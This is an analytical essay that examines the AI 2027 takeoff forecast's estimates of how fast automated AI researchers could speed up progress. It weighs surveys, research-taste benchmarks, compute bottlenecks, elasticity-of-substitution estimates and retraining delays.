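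The mean depends heavily on Researcher 3, who thought that 60 years of progress would happen in three years. Without this researcher, it falls from 5 to 3.5. Forethought recruited the researchers through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made two adjustments. They first doubled the 5 to get the speedup in software, because the researchers were estimating the pace of AI progress as a whole and software accounts for only about half of that. Strictly, software would need to go only 9 times faster, because the hardware half still contributes at its old pace.

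They also applied the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, because the interviewers had specified copies with the abilities of existing staff, while every SAR matches the company's best researcher. Multiplying 5 by 2 and 2.5 gives 25. The published result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

### How far the two estimates agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland found the second and third methods more reliable than the first and were surprised that they "converged to a similar answer". They set the SAR's multiplier at 25.

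The two methods aren't independent, since both include the factor of 2.5. Both estimates would halve if the true value were at the low end of its range, 1.25, and double if it were at the high end. So their agreement is no evidence about this factor, and can at most support the rest of the calculation.

The two methods' other estimates agree less well. Before adjusting for the quality of the researchers, both methods describe nearly the same company, with 30 times as many workers who are each 30 times as fast. But the method based on the compute poll gives a software speedup of 7 × 3 = 21, while the one based on interviews gives 5 × 2 = 10.

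The final estimates are close only because Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the diversity penalty in one method and not the other. The imagined company in the interviews had copies of every employee, so it kept the variety of its original staff. But the adjustment replaces them all with SARs, which are mostly copies of one another, so the same penalty should apply and would reduce the 24 to about 12.

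Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later approached the question from the opposite direction with Lifland's help. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, begin with how much a company would lose if its researchers became slower, fewer and less able. They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total compute to use:

| | Working time | Staff | Ability of staff |
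|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | No better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Today's mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with SARs, whose staff do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match what SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of around 20 times.

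AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has one-fifth as many. The larger multiple for AutomatedCorp allows for each extra worker adding less as a company grows. Under the post's assumptions, each difference in staff changes the speed of progress by a factor of about 3, which is also Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for the effect of having 30 times as many workers.

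The argument fails if companies already have about as many researchers as their compute can support. Less research labour would then slow progress a lot, but more would hardly speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this objection makes a big difference. The compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold over the previous 12 years, so it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at just the present level. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show how much slower SlowCorp would be, and the estimate of 20 depends on a guess about that.

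The post is not a fully separate check, because its figures for the number and speed of the automated researchers are essentially those of AI 2027. It also assumes that the AIs have overcome any lack of diversity. The three estimates are easier to compare when all of them either include the penalty or leave it out:

| Basis of the SAR estimate | No loss of diversity | With the middle of the forecast's penalty |
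|---|---|---|
| Compute poll | 52 | 26 |
| Interviews | 24 | 12 |
| Slow corporations | 20 | 10 |

The forecast's SAR multiplier of 25 combines the compute-poll estimate with the penalty and the interview estimate without it. If SARs lose as much diversity as Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, two of the three estimates are less than half the forecast's figure. A lower SAR multiplier would also lower the SIAR's multiplier of 250, which is the SAR's 25 multiplied by 10.

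## Research taste as the engine of the later steps

Lifland described research taste to AXRP as a multiplier on experiment compute, so that someone with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same chips. Suppose two teams at an AI company are trying to make a model cheaper to train. They have the same number of chips and equally good programmers, and each can run 30 experiments a month. The first team spends many of its runs on small adjustments and on questions whose answers it could have guessed, and after a month it has found one improvement worth keeping. The second team skips those runs, tests ideas that would matter more if they worked, and notices when an odd result points to something better. It finds three improvements of the same value in that month, so it has three times the research taste of the first.

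The later steps of the takeoff forecast depend on research taste. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same speed and the same number of copies as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The company's chips also stay the same, and coding was already superhuman two milestones earlier. The rise in the progress multiplier from 25 to 250 therefore has to come from better thinking, which mostly means better taste.

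Lifland said on AXRP that a very fast takeoff would probably come mostly from improved research taste, because it makes each experiment more valuable, while extra coding alone soon stops helping. Taste also has a ceiling, but he expects that limit to matter later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same point to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. According to the objection, if 10% of researchers' time goes on a task that AI can't accelerate, research can never go more than 10 times faster. They reply with an imaginary AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time and got no faster, research could still speed up more than twofold, because each experiment would teach the company more. The logic is sound,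 because Amdahl's law limits how often a team can repeat the research cycle, not how much it learns each time. But it remains an empirical question whether an AI can learn ten times as much from an experiment as the best human does.

### Eight answers and the multiplier of 250

The forecast's value for taste comes from the same survey that supplied the factor of 2.5 in the SAR's multiplier. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and eight answered. Their median estimate was that a company whose researchers all matched the best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all at the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. The median estimate for the effect of taste alone, excluding engineering skill, was 3.25.

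They use the 3.25 for AIs beyond the SAR, on the grounds that engineering will no longer be what holds research back. An SIAR is two such jumps above the best researcher, so the ratio has to be squared:

SIAR multiplier = 25 × 3.25² ≈ 25 × 10 = 250

Without rounding, the result is 264. Squaring also magnifies any error in the survey's answer:

| Best researcher's taste relative to the median | SIAR's taste relative to the best researcher | SIAR multiplier |
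|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3.25 (survey) | 10.6 | 264 |
| 4 | 16 | 400 |
| 5 | 25 | 625 |

If the true ratio were 2, the 95 years of human-only work between SIAR and ASI would take almost a year at a constant multiplier of 100. At a multiplier of 250, it would take less than five months.

An overestimate in the survey would also inflate the SAR's multiplier. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's original guess of 4, the factor of 2.5 would have been 2, and the multiplier 20 instead of 25.

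The calculation also assumes that each further jump in ability is worth as much as the jump from median to best. The eight respondents had seen median and excellent colleagues at work, but nobody had seen a researcher two jumps above the best.

### Whether the gap between colleagues is really taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland also base their belief in large differences in research taste on what they have seen and heard from researchers at AI companies, and on differences in salary. All of this evidence depends on what people in the industry think of one another. A researcher with a famous result attracts better colleagues, more chips and a better choice of projects, so the next success comes partly from those advantages as well as from judgement.

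Luck can also look like taste. Imagine 100 researchers with identical taste, each of whom attempts ten projects with a 10% chance of success. The median researcher will have one success, and the luckiest will, more often than not, have at least four. Judged by successes alone, the luckiest would then seem at least four times as good as the median, a wider gap than the survey's 3.25, despite having the same taste. Colleagues see more of each other's work than a count of successes, so the survey probably picked up some real differences. But major research projects are so slow and few that luck must account for part of the gap.

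*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can tell in advance which research ideas will work. In the study, 25 researchers in language processing compared pairs of competing ideas from published papers and judged which had done better in experiments. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the best performer on each topic, picked after the results were known, raised accuracy to only 60%.

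The test was difficult for the experts, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, couldn't run experiments, and saw a subset of pairs that Wen and colleagues had selected as challenging. Taste may also show mainly in how people respond to results as they come in. Still, if some researchers are several times better than their colleagues, the difference doesn't seem to come from their first guesses about whether an idea will work.

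Another objection is that, even if taste is real, AIs may not be able to improve it without much compute. Researchers acquire taste largely by watching experiments succeed and fail. If AIs have to learn it the same way, their taste can improve only as fast as a fixed supply of chips produces new results. Old lessons also become less useful as methods change.

AIs do have one advantage here, because they can study far more past experiments than any person. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 past comparisons between ideas and let it look up earlier papers. Its accuracy on newer ideas rose from 52% to 77% without any new experiments. On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, it got 29 right and the experts got 22 right, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45%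 to 54%, so a model seems to need a lot of general ability to learn much from such records.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the finding that this skill can be taught. Small models trained on past results matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at forecasting which idea would succeed. Neither result settles whether records of past research contain enough information to take an AI well past the best humans on questions that arise only at the frontier.

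### How far taste could rise above the best humans

Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments. They start from how much people differ in this skill. They suggest that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times and possibly 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the average person couldn't do AI research at all. The distribution seems to have a heavy tail, with a few people far above the rest, and they see no sign of it levelling off at the top.

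To guess how far research taste can rise above today's best, the AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast borrows from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something long-lasting will probably last about as long again. In the forecast's "hand-wavy" version, the best taste possible for a human could be as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. Among a thousand or a million Earths' worth of people, there might be someone with about 10 times the taste of the best person alive, which is roughly the level of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Other kinds of mind could go further, because large numbers of SIARs could redesign the "brain", changing its size, its architecture and the way it learns.

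The figure of 10 is higher than Kokotajlo and Lifland's other assumptions suggest. If the "ordinary peers" are colleagues at the same company, the Lindy argument adds one more 3.25-fold jump, and an SIAR needs two. The larger population doesn't obviously supply the second. Elsewhere in the forecast, they treat research ability within the company as lognormal. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the median's taste, a lognormal curve implies that the best of a million would have 1.9 times that researcher's taste, and the best of a billion 3 times.

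A heavier tail would give larger figures. Under a power law, where every thousandfold increase in the number of people improves the best of them by the same factor, those figures would be about 3.7 and 14. A lognormal curve would also give larger figures if frontier staff are up to 10 times better than typical researchers, because the spread in the wider population would then be larger. So a tenfold lead within the range of possible humans is conceivable, but it depends on the shape of the tail, which nobody has measured.

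None of this puts a ceiling on AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that the human maximum is unlikely to be the true one. But taste is limited by the need to run experiments. If the best human researchers need 40 runs to find and confirm an improvement, an AI with perfect judgement still needs at least one, so it can cut the number of runs by at most a factor of 40. To be 1,000 times better, it would also have to find improvements worth 25 times as much, and there may not be enough of those.

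In the story, the progress multiplier keeps rising and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into this number and think the story would go much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000. The number is so large partly because the multiplier is defined relative to unaided humans, which makes it infinite for any discovery that humans could never make. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading the million as a kind of average over fields where AIs are 1,000 times faster and fields where they are infinitely faster. Such an average has no definite value, so the million can't be checked as a measure of speed.

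### Measuring the taste of AI systems

The AI Futures Project's newer model uses two quantities to estimate how quickly AIs' research taste improves. One is the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste, which still comes mostly from surveys. The other is a slope, which is how fast AIs move through the human range of taste as their effective compute grows. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues estimate the slope from how quickly AIs in other fields went from weak human performance to the best human performance.

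In August 2026, Lifland raised his median for the ratio from 3.7 to 4 and for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo kept his medians at 4 and 3. In the original formula, a ratio of 4 would give an SIAR multiplier of 400.

Lifland made the change after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, a group that measures AI systems' research ability. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100 chip. To separate taste from coding, they had participants only describe experiments and interpret the results, while Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 implemented the experiments for everyone. The problems are secret so that models can't be trained on them. In an example problem that Jaffe and Sherburn left out of the test, the task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about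 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, to train the best small model.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject before attempting the problems. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline. A model that needed half as much compute as that expert to reach the same score had a compute multiplier of 2.

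| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.0 roughly matched the best experts on these problems and Opus 5.5 outperformed them, at around a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

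On the same scale, an SIAR would need a multiplier of about 10.6, if the experts were as good as a frontier company's best researcher. Models would go from 2.3 to 10.6 in under seven months at the recent pace, or in about two and a half years at the earlier pace. The forecast's estimate of 19 human-only years might suggest a much slower route to superhuman taste. But the recent trend covers a short period, when companies were adding chips and already using AI in their research, and the human-only estimate excludes both.

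A large saving in compute can lead to only a small improvement in the final result on a single problem, as the last column of the table shows. Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half of their compute, but after the full 40 hours its results were only 14% better than theirs, on a scale that starts from a deliberately weak solution. Final results have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. By the end of a run, most of the easy gains are gone and extra efficiency adds little. A company can move on to another problem at that point, so the compute multiplier is still the better match for the forecast's idea of taste, as long as good problems don't run out.

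More thinking also helped. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that an SAR's extra thinking would improve its taste by a factor of 2 to 8. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, raising Opus 5.0 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased its multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29. Forcing it to keep thinking between experiments added about another 38%, though the interval around that figure includes no gain. Together these gains come to about a factor of 3. An SAR workforce would think far more than this, but nobody knows how long the returns continue.

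Real research seldom comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the comparison was harsh because the experts who set the standard could see their scores. The models also tended not to check whether a result would repeat, which would hurt more in messier work. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

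Jaffe and Sherburn then sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and a few altered a single published method. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The results show models overtaking experts at combining known methods well. The case for taste hundreds of times better than a human's depends on AIs discovering new architectures and learning algorithms, which this test can't measure.

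Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much models can still improve at one component of research taste, predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Models have closed about half of the gap between the error of a crude rule, which assumes that the next score will equal the last one, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which would leave little room for further improvement because no researcher can predict noise. Improvement from today's level could still be valuable, because an AI doesn't have to run an experiment if it can confidently predict the result.

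The least tested part of taste is the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn fixed in advance. Anthropic's benchmark for it, TASTE, scores models on how well they agree with experienced safety researchers about which research proposals are better. It concentrates on cases where the researchers agree with one another, because there is no other standard of correctness. Such a test can show that a model has caught up with human judgement, but a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with the consensus. *TastyBench* instead ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. That removes the need for expert judges, but citations also depend on fame and fashion, so this measure has the reputation problem too.

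This gap in the evidence matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Project's newer model and kept Kokotajlo's other estimates, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps software progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it carries over from single-chip problems to research at frontier companies, and that AIs improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

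## Limits set by computing power for experiments

Better taste makes each experiment more useful, but running it still takes chips. The takeoff forecast holds the supply of chips fixed from March 2027 while research labour multiplies. With superhuman AI researchers (SARs), 900 times as much labour as before shares the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this bottleneck among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The objection is that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point more labour may add almost nothing.

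In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the forecasters' claim that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute. Sceptics answer that AIs able to economise on experiments much better than people would already have to be smarter than people. On this view, an intelligence explosion could start only after AI had passed human level, so it couldn't help AI get there. Alexander thinks this argument is directionally right but too strong, because smaller savings, such as those from faster thinking, are still possible and they compound. He also cites surveys in which researchers expected AI help to speed up their work somewhat on the same compute. But the Forethought interviews assumed that compute would keep growing, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if it stopped.

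Kokotajlo and Lifland also respond to the broader claim that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress. In one version of this claim, companies discover better algorithms mainly by adapting to ever more compute, so discoveries would run out if compute stopped growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies pay their top researchers very highly and that models have kept improving at a fixed cost. They also cite their survey comparing the best researchers with median ones, which assumed a fixed compute budget.

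The survey is small, but it directly addresses the case where the number of chips stays fixed. The other two replies are weaker because models improved at a fixed cost while companies' total compute was growing fast, and nobody knows how many of those improvements the companies would have found without that growth.

### What Amdahl's law limits

Under Amdahl's law, if a task takes 10% of a project's time and can't be sped up, the whole project can get at most 10 times faster. The speedup stays well below that limit unless the rest of the work gets very much faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one of which is spent on a task that can't be sped up, such as collecting data from people. If AI does everything else 10 times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speedup of 5.3 times. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project takes 1.09 weeks, a speedup of 9.2 times.

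Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better-chosen experiments teach more per run, which allows progress to exceed this cap. With a cap of 10, if each project is worth N times as much, progress can go up to 10 × N times as fast. The SAR's multiplier of 25 then requires projects 2.5 times as valuable as today's. The multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) requires projects 25 times as valuable, and the multiplier of 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires projects 200 times as valuable.

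The reply hardly applies to a superhuman coder (SC), which by definition need not choose experiments any better than people do. It also assumes that a more valuable experiment needs no more computing power than an ordinary one. If the most informative experiments are also the largest, a company with excellent research taste will run fewer of them and lose part of the gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede much of the objection when they write that, without better selection of experiments, hardware shortages and waiting times would bring sharply diminishing returns.

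They expect AI-generated data to ease the problem of collecting data from people. A September 2026 assessment by a group of 22, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that such data has worked in mathematics and coding, where models can check their attempts quickly (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). AI research may also suit the method, because agents can test a change and see whether it helps. But those tests are experiments, so easing the data shortage this way requires more chips.

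### How well labour can replace compute

Research is often more flexible than in Amdahl's law, where no other work can replace the slow task. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team short of people can run more experiments with less thought. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can keep making large gains by adding only one of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits the gains from adding more of the other.

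The standard formula, called the constant-elasticity production function, combines compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort:

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. For a simple example, let compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weights, and then increase only the labour:

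| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, the results match those from Amdahl's law with half of the time spent on a task that AI can't speed up. Small differences in σ matter a lot once labour is plentiful. For example, 900 times the labour multiplies output by 8 if σ is 0.8 and by 30 if σ is 1.

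The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) uses the Cobb–Douglas case to estimate how much AI coding help is worth to researchers. In this version, the two inputs are code and all other work, instead of labour and compute. If coding takes half of researchers' time and they produce 8 times as much code, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar assumption without naming it. They assumed that every tenfold cut in compute leaves researchers with 40% of their speed. This is the Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of 0.4 on compute, and it sets no upper limit on the speedup. Combining this rule with their guess about the extra workers, they estimated that 900 times the labour would give a speedup of about 21 before any gain in quality, which falls between the table's rows for 0.8 and 1.

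For coding alone, their views imply stronger limits. With equal weights, a σ of 0.8 gives a speedup of 5.3 when coding is 100 times faster, close to the forecast's 5 for a superhuman coder. With unlimited coding labour, the speedup is 16, close to the roughly 15 that Lifland recalled on AXRP from the group's newer model. The forecasters therefore treat coding and compute as complements. AI Futures Project writes that further gains in coding "matter less and less" as experiment compute runs short. The maximum speedup from coding is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 in the newer model.

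### When progress can accelerate on fixed chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ implies once AIs can fully replace human researchers. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further.

If σ is above 1, the extra labour keeps adding to research effort, and progress accelerates when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. For progress to accelerate, r then has to be above 2 with a weight of one half, or above 3 with a weight of one third. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, and progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could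 then cause this acceleration without help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) show in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that giving compute a weight of about two thirds cuts the effective returns by a factor of about 3, to below 1. Without that deduction, Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The same data can therefore support or rule out an intelligence explosion, depending on how the calculation treats compute.

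The deduction can't be applied directly to the forecast's r of 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that number from survey answers about how fast a whole company would progress on its existing compute, so it already reflects some of the shortage. They also report an objection from Erdil and Barnett, who expect r to be near or below 1 after accounting for the need for compute and data. Erdil and Barnett think that even if r started above 1, it would fall below 1 before software became 10 times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these limits matter but think r will stay well above 1.

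### What four companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies reacted as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

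They measured compute in two ways. The raw-compute version counts the computing power available for research. The frontier-experiment version divides that amount by the compute the company used to train models that year, which gives the number of full-scale experiments it could run. The second version allows for the possibility that a company with larger models needs larger experiments to improve them.

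| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for influences on both wages and compute use | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Labour and compute substitute easily for each other in the main estimate that uses raw compute, but hardly at all in the one that uses frontier experiments. The second estimate puts σ, the elasticity of substitution, at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

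A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both results. Over several years, a company's wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the company's training runs grow 100-fold. It gives the same number of researchers 100 times as much compute, while the cost of a researcher relative to compute rises 20-fold. The company therefore seems to have substituted compute for labour very readily.

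But a full-scale experiment now costs 10 times as much as before, because it needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit. Wages have only doubled, so experiments have become five times more expensive relative to researchers. The company still runs as many full-scale experiments per researcher as before, so on this view it hasn't substituted labour for experiments, and σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version that uses raw compute has better data. But taking the size of training runs into account changes the estimate completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

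A lack of data also seriously weakens the frontier-experiment estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. The estimate then depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices, and those numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed much.

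The raw-compute result is less stable than the paper suggests. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That moves the estimate from substitutes (σ above 1) to complements (σ below 1), though the margin of error includes 1.

All these estimates also come from a period when compute per researcher was rising. In a takeoff with a fixed number of chips, it would fall sharply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AIs need about as much compute to run as today's models. Data from companies that have employed at most thousands of researchers can't provide much evidence about how research would go with millions.

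### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the dispute is about how large experiments have to be. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson says a key question is whether algorithmic improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they find it unclear whether experiments need to do so.

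Researchers can already use very small models to predict how performance will improve with scale. But some improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low.

More efficient algorithms don't automatically let the company run more full-scale experiments. If a discovery halves the compute needed for any given level of ability, the company can run its old experiments with half the compute. But it will usually also train a more capable model, and experiments relevant to that model may need as much compute as the old ones did. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for research and training by the same proportion. The company gets more full-scale experiments only if it accepts a smaller improvement in its next model.

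Chan and colleagues suggest that AIs might also work around the compute shortage by becoming better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, favouring approaches that need less compute, or finding improvements by reasoning alone. The group's newer model leaves out the shift to less compute-heavy research, which Lifland gives as one reason to expect a slightly faster takeoff than the model predicts. The gain depends on how much valuable research needs less compute, which nobody has measured.

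Better prediction from small experiments is the most important of these possibilities, because it could help even if σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu treat AI researchers as more labour of the same quality, but an AI with better taste makes each hour of chip time more productive. If labour is plentiful and can't replace compute at all, 900 times the labour adds nothing, but learning 10 times as much from every experiment still makes progress 10 times faster. In their formula for frontier experiments, a company would get the same effect by testing ideas at a thousandth of full size and extrapolating reliably, because it could run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one at full size.

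A low σ would therefore count much more against the forecast's early speedups, which rely on large amounts of labour, than against its later ones, which rely on taste. It would not make the later ones likely, because Jaffe and Sherburn's small-scale tests of taste couldn't show whether the models' improvements would carry over to frontier models.

### Waiting for the next training run

Many algorithmic discoveries produce a better AI researcher only after the company trains a model that uses them. The takeoff forecast leaves out this delay, and its multiplier rises smoothly between milestones.

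Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The forecast's median time from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is two months. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, the forecast's median takeoff of 13 months would fit only about four generations, however fast the AIs did their research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland address retraining in a footnote, citing an analysis which concludes that it is unlikely to decide whether a software intelligence explosion happens. This conclusion leaves open how much retraining would slow an explosion, which matters more for a forecast of one year. They also explain that after the SC arrives, the company in their story generally continues training existing models instead of starting from scratch.

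A company can save time by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run, as Chan and colleagues point out, or by using better algorithms to shorten the run. If research makes training 16 times more efficient, for example, the company could use a factor of 4 to cut a three-month run to about three weeks, and the other factor of 4 to make the new model more capable. Shorter runs therefore mean smaller improvements per generation.

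Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far these methods can go. The methods probably work least well for new architectures and learning algorithms, which are more likely to require training from scratch. Taste far above the human level may depend on such changes.

The AI Futures Project's newer model also left out retraining until August 2026, when the group began to simulate the leading company's training run. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely and slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. The group acknowledges that it may have missed other similar delays.

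### Companies keep adding chips

The forecast holds the supply of chips fixed, although the leading companies' hardware has recently grown by around four times a year. Including that growth raises research effort most when σ is low, which is also when the compute objection is strongest. In the earlier example with 900 times the labour, four times the chips raises research effort from 2 to 8 if σ is 0.5. If σ is 2, effort rises only from 240 to 256, because labour was already making up for the missing chips.

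New chips may not let a company run more useful experiments. If experiments have to be as large as frontier training runs, and the company uses its new chips to make those runs four times larger, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. To run more, it would have to devote a larger share of its chips to research and accept a smaller training run than it otherwise could have had.

Steady growth in chips also can't produce an explosion by itself when σ is below 1. It raises the ceiling on research effort at a steady rate, so progress can be faster than on fixed hardware but won't keep accelerating. Lifland told AXRP that he expects compute growth to slow a lot in the 2030s, so an SC that arrives late would get less help from new hardware than one that arrives in 2027.

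The forecast's assumption is cautious because it leaves out these chips, but the evidence for its other inputs comes from years when the number of chips was growing. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r from such a period are probably too high for a company with fixed hardware, because some of the gains attributed to software research may have depended on growing compute. Including the missing chips would speed up the forecast's projected progress, while lowering r to correct for this bias would slow it down.

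## The step from superhuman AI research to general superintelligence

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is far better than any person at improving AI, but it might still be a mediocre lawyer or a poor judge of a business plan. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) can't have such gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this last step would take 95 years with only humans doing the research, or about two months with AI doing it.

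No outside estimate exists for this step to compare with the one in AI 2027. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave figures only for the two earlier steps.

### Measuring the distance in jumps

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the distance to general superintelligence with the previous step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). They count that previous step as one jump, which is twice the distance from a company's median researcher to its best.

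Part of the remaining distance comes from a stricter standard for AI research itself. SIAR and ASI both require twice the best human's lead over the median researcher, but SIAR uses the median at a leading company, while ASI uses the lower median of the whole field. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the field's median researcher is slightly better than the company's worst, and assume that the worst is as far below the company's median as the best is above it. Under these assumptions, the lead required of an ASI is a little under twice the lead required of an SIAR, and making up the difference takes a bit less than one jump.

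AI 2027 adds about half a jump for the rest of the distance, which is everything outside AI research. Its total is 1.25 jumps, so the stricter standard must account for the other 0.75.

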